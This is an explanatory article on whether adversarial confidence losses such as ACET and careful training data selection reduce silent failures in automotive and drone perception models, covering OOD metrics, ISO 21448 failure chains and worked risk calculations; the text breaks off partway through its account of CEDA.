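# Do adversarial confidence losses and training data selection reduce failures in safety-critical perception models?

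## Perception failures and the two proposed remedies

A perception model is trained to describe its surroundings from sensor data, for example by giving the class and position of each object in view. Automated cars, drones and trains use such models because nobody can write rules that recognise a pedestrian in every posture, coat and light. Some of the models' mistakes can kill people. Two proposed remedies change how a model is trained. The first adds a term to the training objective that lowers the model's confidence on inputs unlike its training data. The second selects the training data more carefully. Either can improve a benchmark score, but a better score doesn't establish that the model will fail less often on the road.

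### What a perception model does and how engineers train it

In a car, a perception model receives camera images, lidar point clouds (laser distance measurements) or radar returns. Its output goes to software that tracks objects and decides when to brake. An object detector outputs labelled boxes, while a segmentation model labels every pixel with a class such as road, person or vehicle. Driver assistance systems also use AI to predict pedestrians' intentions, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drone that has to locate pedestrians in ordinary camera images during an emergency landing. They argue that only machine learning can supply this information. On a train, images from a forward-facing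 camera are used to locate obstacles on the track.

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe the usual training recipe. A team records a dataset of inputs $x_i$, such as camera images, and annotators attach the correct output $y_i$ to each. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the network computes a score $f_k(x)$ for every class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

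$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \exp f_2(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

The loss on one example is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_{y}(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of examples.

Suppose the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the object is a pedestrian, the loss is only 0.07. If it is a cyclist, the loss is 3.07, and the next adjustment makes a much larger correction. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, and that this standard loss ignores the difference.

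A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax value, 0.936 in the example. Abrecht and colleagues reject reading this as a 94% chance of being right, because softmax divides a total of one among a fixed list of classes. An object that belongs to none of these classes still receives values that add up to one, and one of them may be very large.

A mathematical result supports this worry for a common kind of network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network behaves as a linear function far enough out in any direction. Multiplying an input by an ever larger number therefore keeps widening the gaps between class scores, and under a mild condition on the weights the confidence approaches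 one for almost every starting input. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. High confidence on images unrelated to the task is still a well-documented problem, and Hein and colleagues cite several cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Familiar (in-distribution) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) inputs come from outside it. Unfamiliar inputs can be near that distribution, such as an animal that resembles one in the training set, or far from it, such as random noise.

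Ferreira and colleagues separate cases that call for different responses. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with no class for dogs, cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road, so low confidence is the best possible output. Fog, a new camera or an ageing sensor instead causes a covariate shift, in which known objects look different but the set of classes stays the same. A pedestrian in fog still has a correct label, so a correct detection would be better than low confidence, though low confidence is better than a confident error.

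Unfamiliar inputs are more likely to produce wrong predictions, according to the review of safe perception in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). But Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. They would therefore judge a run-time monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. The same caution applies to a training method whose only reported result is better separation of familiar from unfamiliar images.

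The system's specification sets a further boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as road types, weather and speeds. The ODD is described in words, while the training distribution consists of pixels or laser points, and the two may not match. An input can therefore be ordinary for the place where the car drives but unfamiliar to the model. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on the streets when city driving was already within the ODD of some systems. Many detection datasets contained no scooters, and a detector would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians.

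### Silent and flagged failures

A silent failure is a wrong output given with enough confidence that the rest of the system acts on it. A flagged failure is a wrong or doubtful output whose low confidence triggers a fallback, in which the car gives more weight to another sensor, starts an emergency manoeuvre or hands control to the driver. Willers and colleagues use this distinction in their proposal for safety evaluation, arguing that a detector need not find every object, but should either report each safety-relevant object or give a low confidence value that lets the system manage the situation.

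*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, into Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving. NHTSA identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, and Electrek reports that in one of them the car killed a pedestrian. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the system that detects degraded visibility might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to a deeper engineering analysis in March 2026, so its findings are preliminary. They also concern a separate visibility detector rather than a classifier's confidence, so they do not test either of the two training remedies.

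### The failure chain in ISO 21448

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. But a perception model can fail to detect a pedestrian even when every component is working properly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the title "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It models the chain of cause and effect from a weakness in the system to an injury (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The table applies this model to a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at night.

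| Link in the chain | Meaning | Pedestrian at night |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit of technical capability | The detector responds weakly to dark, low-contrast figures |
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of the scenario that activates the insufficiency | An unlit road and a pedestrian in dark clothing |
| Output insufficiency | The resulting deficient output of one element | The detector reports no pedestrian in frame after frame |
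| Hazardous behaviour | The dangerous action, or inaction, of the whole vehicle | The car keeps its speed |
| Harm | Injury, if the scenario permits it and nobody regains control | The car hits the pedestrian before the driver brakes |

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* names lighting and speed as two common limits of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. ISO instead gives an example of unnecessary braking, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

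An error early in the chain does not always affect the final result. Willers and colleagues note that a detector can miss a pedestrian for a single frame without consequence, because tracking software is designed on the assumption that people do not vanish within milliseconds. Several consecutive misses are much more serious. Misses are also a problem for any remedy that relies on confidence, because if the detector outputs no box, there may be no low score to trigger a fallback.

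The 2022 edition of the standard remains current. Its replacement, the second edition, was still only a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026).

### The two remedies

An adversarial confidence loss is a training term that lowers a model's confidence near unfamiliar inputs. During training, the algorithm takes an unfamiliar image, often noise, searches slightly altered versions for the one on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. The ordinary loss meanwhile continues to train the model to answer correctly on the labelled data. The search is needed because a model can have low confidence on an image but high confidence on a slightly altered version of it. Hein and colleagues found that models trained on noise images without the search still made high-confidence predictions near those images. Their method with the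 search, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), is the best-known example of this approach.

"Adversarial confidence loss" is a descriptive label, not a standard name, and similar phrases in the literature mean other things. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), "confidence training with adversarial loss" refers to a second network that estimates confidence. It is trained against a discriminator, a network trained to identify which of two image domains a confidence map came from. In the PyTorch-OOD software library, the `ConfidenceLoss` class (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf*) makes the model output a separate confidence number alongside its class prediction. Readers therefore need to see the formula to judge a claim about a "confidence loss". Adversarial training is also different. It teaches the model to label deliberately perturbed familiar inputs correctly,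 whereas an adversarial confidence loss teaches it to favour no label on unfamiliar inputs.

The second remedy is training data selection. A test fleet records far more than annotators can label, so a team uses a data selection criterion, a rule for choosing which recordings to label and train on. The rule may require a certain share of night scenes or favour rare objects. In active learning, the current model's uncertainty helps determine the next batch. Selection changes how much each kind of situation counts in the average loss. Abrecht and colleagues explain this using the usual definition of risk as exposure times severity. Standard training reflects exposure, since frequent situations dominate the average, but ignores severity. A team can account for severity by weighting the loss or by including dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road.

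In the night-time example, adding more night scenes to the training set should reduce the functional insufficiency itself, so that the detector finds the pedestrian. A confidence loss would leave the insufficiency in place and try to stop the deficient output from leading to hazardous behaviour by flagging the failure. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) places run-time error detection, followed by a warning or a handover, under "safe fail", and techniques that narrow the gap between a model's performance in training and in operation under "safety margins". A confidence loss belongs in the first category and data selection, in most uses, in the second.

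A confidence loss can therefore work as intended without making any additional predictions correct. It improves safety only if a fallback receives the confidence signal in time and responds usefully. Data selection needs no fallback, but it helps only with situations that a person or a rule has found in the recordings.

### Where the remedies sit in the Bosch list

In 2020 Willers and colleagues, engineers at the German automotive supplier Bosch, listed nine safety concerns about deep learning in perception and ten approaches to mitigating them. Two of the concerns correspond to the remedies discussed here. The first on their list is that the development data may approximate the real world poorly because of bias, missing conditions or differences in camera placement between vehicles. The fifth is unreliable confidence information, for which they cite the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

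To address unrepresentative data, they propose, among other measures, a well-justified two-step data acquisition strategy. The team first specifies the factors that matter in the ODD, such as weather, road types, objects and sensor tolerances, and checks that the recordings contain them in suitable proportions. It then analyses the raw data for gaps that this verbal description would miss, for example by training a model that compresses images into a small set of variables and sampling from those. To address unreliable confidence, they propose methods that make the output trustworthy. They list reliable confidence as a mitigation for five of the nine concerns, including distributional shift over time and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations.

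An adversarial confidence loss fits under that heading by its purpose, but Willers and colleagues do not name one there. Their examples are calibration, which rescales a model's probabilities to match its observed accuracy, and Bayesian methods, which estimate uncertainty by running the network many times with randomly varied weights. They list adversarial training elsewhere, as a defence against manipulated inputs. A supplier can therefore cite the 2020 list in support of the goal of an adversarial confidence loss, but not the method.

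In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original, published a revision with fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, data preparation, the characteristics of neural networks, and evaluation. They split the single concern about unrepresentative data into four, covering the limits of any ODD specification, insufficient coverage of the ODD, bias, and mismatch between development data and operational data. They also broadened the concern about unreliable confidence to cover the difficulty of quantifying uncertainty, and warned that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution.

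The revision also dropped the mitigations. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a mitigation usually can't be evaluated without a concrete system and task, while the concerns apply across projects. More importantly for this question, they added a concern that the selection of training data and the design of the loss function could themselves cause failures. Extra data for a rare case may change performance on other cases, and adversarial training may reduce accuracy on normal inputs or robustness to some kinds of image corruption. A team that makes such choices should justify them and provide evidence about possible negative effects.

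Neither publication measures how well any remedy works. The 2020 list proposes remedies and argues which concerns each should address, while the 2024 revision covers only the concerns. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, and add that in many cases no analysis can determine the threshold at which a model counts as safe.

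## Choosing the failure rate to reduce

Whether a training method reduces failures depends on which failure rate is measured. A retrained detector may miss fewer pedestrians but also make the car brake for more shadows. A classifier may assign low confidence to noise images, as intended, and still make just as many confident mistakes on ordinary streets. Both developers could truthfully report progress, but they would be reporting different rates.

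### What the usual metrics leave out

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Share of labelled test inputs with a wrong top answer | Confidence, unfamiliar inputs, severity |
| Miss rate | Share of real objects that no output box matches | False alarms, the importance of the object, whether misses come in a row |
| False alarms | Boxes that match no real object, per image or per kilometre | Misses, and whether the car would have braked |
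| Mean average precision (mAP) | Detection quality over all confidence thresholds, averaged over classes | The threshold in use, severity |
| AUROC | Chance that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one | The threshold in use, the share of unfamiliar inputs, errors on familiar ones |
| FPR95 | Share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones | Every other threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs, errors on familiar ones |

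A detector that outputs more boxes usually finds more objects but also reports more that aren't there, so a miss rate means little unless false alarms are reported too. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, links false alarms to phantom braking and misses to a failure to react to real hazards.

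To compute mAP, a tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step and records precision (the share of output boxes that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Part of that area comes from thresholds that no one would use in a car, so mAP can rise without any change in performance at the threshold in use. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), from a widely used driving dataset, combines mAP with errors in the position and orientation of the boxes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that both scores treat all errors equally, even when the errors require quite different responses from the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed.

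AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. A deployed monitor has to run at one threshold, though, and that threshold determines how many false alarms it raises. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, includes several monitors with a useful AUROC for some kinds of anomaly but a poor false alarm rate overall. AUROC can also look too good when unfamiliar inputs are rare, according to *What Information Matters?* (2026), and they are presumably rare on most roads.

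The threshold that FPR95 fixes may not be usable in a car. It rejects 5% of familiar inputs, which for a camera running at ten frames per second means one frame every two seconds on average. A system that handed control to the driver each time would be useless, so it would need a lower threshold or a rule that waits for several doubtful frames. In either case, the published FPR95 would no longer describe the system's behaviour.

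Papers use the same metric name for different measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR95 as in the table, but *OOD-RL-Bench* and *What Information Matters?* fix the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at 95% and report the share of familiar ones the monitor flags by mistake. *Average of Pruning* (2023) notes that AUROC and FPR95 are also used to compare correct predictions with misclassified ones, with no unfamiliar inputs involved. Before comparing two figures, a reader has to check which inputs each paper counts as positive. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found published results that look comparable but are different metrics because the papers made this choice differently.

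### The silent failure rate

None of the six metrics counts silent failures. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two easily confused rates. Selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs whose output is both wrong and accepted. Suppose model A accepts 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 10 of them wrong, while model B accepts 900 and gets 18 wrong. Both have a selective risk of 2%, but B produces nearly twice as many silent failures. Selective risk is useful to a patient deciding how far to trust an accepted diagnosis, but counting failures over a fleet's driving requires generalized risk.

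A system can avoid silent failures by making fewer errors or by catching the errors it makes, and Traub and colleagues argue that an evaluation must cover both together. AUROC doesn't, even when testers use it to measure how well confidence scores separate correct from incorrect predictions, because it doesn't account for how many predictions are incorrect. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing the usual summary based on selective risk with generalized risk averaged over all thresholds substantially changed the ranking on five of the six datasets.

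Generalized risk still assumes that all inputs come from one distribution. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, mix in unfamiliar inputs and treat every accepted one as an error. If all errors have equal weight and the denominator is all inputs, the silent failure rate at confidence threshold $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1-\pi)\,P(\text{wrong and confidence} \ge t \mid \text{familiar}) + \pi\,P(\text{confidence} \ge t \mid \text{unfamiliar})$$

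where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The unfamiliar part contains no condition "wrong", because no answer is correct for an object outside the model's list of classes. Under covariate shift a correct label does exist, so foggy images belong in the familiar part, or in a further part with their own share and their own error rate. For a detector, an object with no box at all also has to count as a silent failure, since the car acts on an apparently empty road.

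A confidence loss acts mainly on the unfamiliar part of the formula and data selection mainly on the familiar part, but each can affect both. A confidence loss may also raise or lower accuracy or confidence on familiar inputs. If a team adds labelled examples of electric scooters to the training set, scooters become familiar and $\pi$ goes down.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 2% are unfamiliar. It misclassifies 245 (2.5%) of the 9,800 familiar inputs, and 60% of those errors pass the confidence threshold. It also accepts 70% of the 200 unfamiliar inputs.

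| Change in training | Silent failures, familiar | Silent failures, unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 140 | 287 |
| Confidence loss cuts acceptance of unfamiliar inputs to 15% | 147 | 30 | 177 |
| Confidence loss cuts acceptance only to 68% | 147 | 136 | 283 |
| Data selection cuts familiar errors by a fifth | 118 | 140 | 258 |

The successful confidence loss removes 38% of silent failures and the weak one about 1%. A method that works on noise but hardly at all on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data could produce either result, depending on which inputs the car encounters. The acceptance rate here resembles the FPR95 that Hein and colleagues report for ACET, but it has to be measured at the car's own threshold and on unfamiliar inputs from its roads. Data selection removes 10% of silent failures, assuming that 60% of the remaining errors are still made with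 high confidence.

The ranking of the remedies depends heavily on $\pi$. If only 0.2% of inputs are unfamiliar, the starting total is about 164. The successful confidence loss reduces it to 153, and data selection reduces it to 134. At these rates, the two remedies give the same total when about 0.54% of inputs (roughly one in 184) are unfamiliar. A test set split equally between familiar and unfamiliar images therefore strongly favours the confidence loss.

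Nobody can choose $\pi$, and Xia and Bouganis expect practitioners to know very little about it. Users can, however, set the relative weight of the two kinds of error, as in Xia and Bouganis's method and in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). For $\pi$, a fair evaluation reports the two parts of the formula separately and shows the total for a range of values of $\pi$.

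FPR95 can improve even while the silent failure rate rises. Xia and Bouganis compared softmax confidence with the energy score, which is computed from the raw class scores before softmax. They tested both on a 200-class image classifier, using iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar inputs. The energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, mostly because it moved misclassified familiar images closer to correctly classified ones. The gap between unfamiliar images and correct predictions hardly changed. A fallback that used this score would therefore catch fewer of the model's mistakes on familiar images. The experiment compared scores computed from an already trained model, so it doesn't show that training with a confidence loss has the same side effect, but a better FPR95 alone can't rule it out.

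### The price in false stops and handovers

Any developer can bring $S(t)$ to zero by raising the threshold until the system rejects every output, including the correct ones. In the example, the classifier is right on 9,555 familiar inputs. Suppose the fallback rejects 2% of these before the confidence loss and 4% after it. Needless rejections then rise from 191 to 382, so the car has 110 fewer silent failures but 191 more occasions to stop or hand over for no reason. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a slow shuttle but not on a motorway, where an unexpected stop is itself dangerous. A silent failure rate should therefore be reported with the rate of needless rejections.

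*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures this trade-off for run-time monitors that use weather, time of day and image quality to predict whether a camera-based detector will miss an object. For misses classed as hazardous, a neural network monitor left the least remaining hazard, 0.09% of frames, but raised needless alarms on 77% of frames. A monitor that guessed at random left 0.23% and raised needless alarms on 43%. The paper's own monitor, built from readable fuzzy rules such as "clear weather, city street, night", raised needless alarms on 3%.

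It also caught none of the hazardous misses and left 0.5% of frames hazardous, the highest share among the five monitors. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the test conditions, from which they had already excluded situations where the detector was unreliable. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the neural network did catch hazardous misses on the same images. These monitors are not confidence losses, but any claim about flagged failures should be checked for the same pattern, because a monitor may have few drawbacks only because it rarely intervenes.

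### Which errors matter, and at what distance

$S(t)$ counts inputs, usually single frames. A wrong frame leads to a crash only if the error involves a relevant object at a dangerous distance, the error lasts long enough, and the planner responds badly.

Standard metrics can give the same score to two equally inaccurate boxes for a truck ahead, one slightly too near and the other slightly too far. But the box that is too far away gives the planner free road where the truck is, as Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. Their alternative metric, NDS-USC, averages NDS with a score for whether each box covers the object as seen from the car and doesn't place it too far away. In simulation, the absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. So mAP is informative, but it accounts for only about half of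 the variance in the collision rate. The comparison comes from the group's own earlier study and favours their metric, so an outside replication would be welcome.

Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model with a loss that gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This is some evidence that a team can get more out of training by first deciding which errors to avoid. *EPSM* (2025) presents a safety metric that scores object and lane detection together, but warns that an offline score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

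Distance turns a confidence value into something physical. Vassilev and colleagues consider a car that approaches a stop sign at $s$ kilometres per hour, with reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$. Its stopping distance in metres is

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Their criterion is that the average confidence of five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance and must not drop below that value afterwards. This confidence threshold is specific to the scenario, not a general safety limit. A detector that becomes confident at 40 metres passes on the dry road but fails on the wet one, even with the same outputs in every frame. A confidence loss could also make a detector do worse on this criterion.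 If training lowers confidence on real but distant signs, the car recognises them later and travels another 13 metres for each second of delay.

A single average detection rate does not show this dependence on distance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* reports an emergency-braking simulation in which a car that started 50 metres from a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The test was harsh because the controller responded only to the current frame and did not brake when the model failed to report the obstacle. Predictions of the crash risk were wrong even when they used detection rates measured separately for each distance band. The predicted range reliably contained the observed risk only after the researchers allowed for both sampling error and changes in the detection rate within each band.

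### Repeated misses and rare situations

The simplest way to turn a frame-level miss rate into a hazard rate is to multiply it by the frequency of situations in which a miss matters. Salvi and colleagues do this for a stopped car ahead. They assume a speed of 40 kilometres per hour, ten frames per second and one stopped car every 500 metres. The car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so a critical situation comes up in $1.11/500 \approx 0.0022$ of frames. Their detector's misperception rate is 0.23, after they exclude the conditions in which it was unreliable. They also assume that every miss leads to a crash:

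$$0.23 \times 0.0022 \times 1 \approx 0.0005 \text{ per frame}$$

At ten frames per second, this amounts to about 18 crashes per hour. No car crashes that often, and Salvi and colleagues intend the figure as a cautious upper bound. It is so high mainly because it leaves out the effect of the tracking software, or tracker, which bridges short gaps in detection.

It is also unclear whether the bound holds. Salvi and colleagues expected it to limit the share of hazardous misses on held-out images, but the 0.5% of hazardous frames left by their monitor is about ten times the bound. The images may contain more cars at close range than one per 500 metres. In that case the two figures describe different mixtures of situations, and one can't be used to check the other.

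The multiplication follows a template by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, whose own case study does include the tracker. Their lidar detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case another five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of that many is at most

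$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^{\,l} (1-p)^{55-l}$$

Salay and colleagues use cautious upper estimates of $p$, 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones. The sum is about 0.00001 for ordinary scenes and 0.002 for crowded ones. Only about 4% of scenes are crowded, but they contribute almost nine tenths of the risk.

| | Camera detector, no credit for the tracker | Lidar detector, with tracker |
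|---|---|---|
| Test data | Varied weather and light | Clear summer days |
| Frames with a miss | 23% | About 5% |
| Misses needed for a crash | 1 | At least 14 |
| Chance of enough misses per stopped car | 0.23 | 0.0001 |
| Critical situations per frame | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Bound per frame | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 |
| Bound per hour at ten frames per second | About 18 | About 0.008 |

The miss rates differ by a factor of less than five, but the bounds differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Almost all of the difference between the bounds comes from assuming that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues say is not true for unusual cars. A detector that misses an oddly shaped vehicle once will probably miss it in every frame, and a tracker can't help with an object that the detector has never reported. If one stopped car in a thousand is missed in this way, the chance of a crash per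 stopped car is at least 0.001, ten times the figure in the table.

Occasional misses of ordinary objects may account for a large share of wrong frames yet cause few crashes. Errors on unfamiliar objects are rarer but probably persist from frame to frame, so $S(t)$ understates the risk of each wrong frame. This is a reason to use a confidence loss, if it lowers confidence on such objects, and equally a reason to use a selection rule that finds them in the recordings. It is also a reason not to use either method on errors that the tracker already compensates for.

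Salay and colleagues also derive from their template a metric that developers can use directly. It counts only the frames in which the detector misses the car immediately ahead. Recall and mAP also count harmless errors, so a training change that removes only those will look like progress.

### Planners that fail on good perception scores

A planner can fail even when perception scores are excellent. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) gave two planners in simulated traffic the true positions of other vehicles with small errors added. They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors in each scenario. An algorithm then searched for errors that would cause a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible. It found such errors in all five scenarios,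 and most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's results on nuScenes. In a left turn across traffic, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision.

The search shows that such failures exist, but not how often they occur. When Sadeghi and colleagues randomly disturbed the error sequences, most soon stopped causing collisions although the perception scores stayed high, so the dangerous combinations appear to be isolated. They could not calculate the total probability of all such combinations, so they could not show that it is below any given safety limit. A lower silent failure rate makes a crash less likely only to the extent that the planner behaves safely despite the remaining errors, and measuring that requires running the perception model and the planner together.

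## Training with an adversarial confidence loss

Standard training does nothing to lower a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because the cross-entropy loss covers only familiar ones. Hein and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% on almost any input that is scaled up far enough. Because of this result, they designed ACET to change the training instead of correcting the confidence values afterwards.

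### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed offsets. Its class scores are then an affine function of the input,

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ and entry $a_k$ of the vector $a$ belong to class $k$. Each pattern holds in one region of the input space, a convex shape with flat faces. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling all fit this description.

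Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In this outermost region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, which grows at the constant rate $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. If $k^*$ is the class with the highest rate, its softmax value is

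$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent contains a negative number multiplied by $\alpha$, so the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches one. The proof assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network, and that $x$ is not one of the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the highest rate.

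Suppose the scores of three classes along such a line are $0.5\alpha$, $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.2\alpha$. The confidence rises from 0.45 at $\alpha = 5$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 20$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$, although the input has not become more like any of the classes.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the confidence at $\alpha = 50$ drops from 0.9999 to 0.988, but at $\alpha = 100$ it is back at 0.9999. Dividing by $T$ slows the growth of every score by the same factor, so the gap between the leading class and the others still grows, and the confidence approaches one for any fixed $T$. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, since these predictions have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the effect.

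Some architectures don't have it. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds less the further an input lies from a particular training example. Far from all the examples, every class score is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a value close to $1/K$. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave a ReLU classifier the same property by adding two density models, $q_{\text{in}}$ for familiar images and $q_{\text{out}}$ for unfamiliar ones. With equal weight on the two, the output for class $k$ becomes

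$$\frac{p_k(x)\,q_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Far from the training data, $q_{\text{out}}$ dominates by construction, so the result approaches $1/K$ whatever the ReLU network computes. This guarantee requires extra components in the deployed model, whereas a training loss adds none.

### What the theorem implies for images

The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because their pixel values have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then clipped them to valid pixel values. For ordinarily trained models on four datasets, 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images still produced confidence above 95%. So limiting pixel values did little to prevent high confidence in these models, at least on noise.

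Other kinds of input, such as time, have no such bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a model that predicts a disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. In its experiments, the predictions reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the observed data.

The theorem also has a narrower scope than some citations suggest. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that it concerns ReLU networks. Many newer vision models use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another, so the proof doesn't cover them as it stands. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites evidence that recent models without convolutions are among the best calibrated, but good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence about inputs far from that data.

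### Building the loss step by step

ACET starts from the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled, familiar images and adds a penalty for confidence on unfamiliar ones. For an unfamiliar image $z$, the penalty is the largest log-confidence over all classes:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_{k}\, \log p_k(z)$$

The penalty is lowest when all classes have the same probability. This minimum is $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ with ten classes and $-4.61$ with a hundred. The penalty rises to nearly 0 at full confidence. Training minimises the total loss, so the penalty pushes the model towards equal probabilities.

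The simplest way to use this penalty is to sample unfamiliar images and average it over them. Hein and colleagues call this confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. Its objective for $N$ labelled images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over unfamiliar images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

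They chose noise for the unfamiliar images because it can stand for anything that isn't in the training set, and because a noise image almost never contains a real object. They made half of the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred the noise to create larger patches of light and dark, and rescaled it to restore the lost contrast.

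CEDA computes the penalty only at the original noise image, so it can miss high confidence on a slightly altered version. Suppose the confidence is 0.10 on the original and 0.98 on the altered version. The penalty at the original is already at its minimum of $-2.30$, so training makes no further correction, even though the penalty at the altered version is $-0.02$ and could still fall by 2.28.

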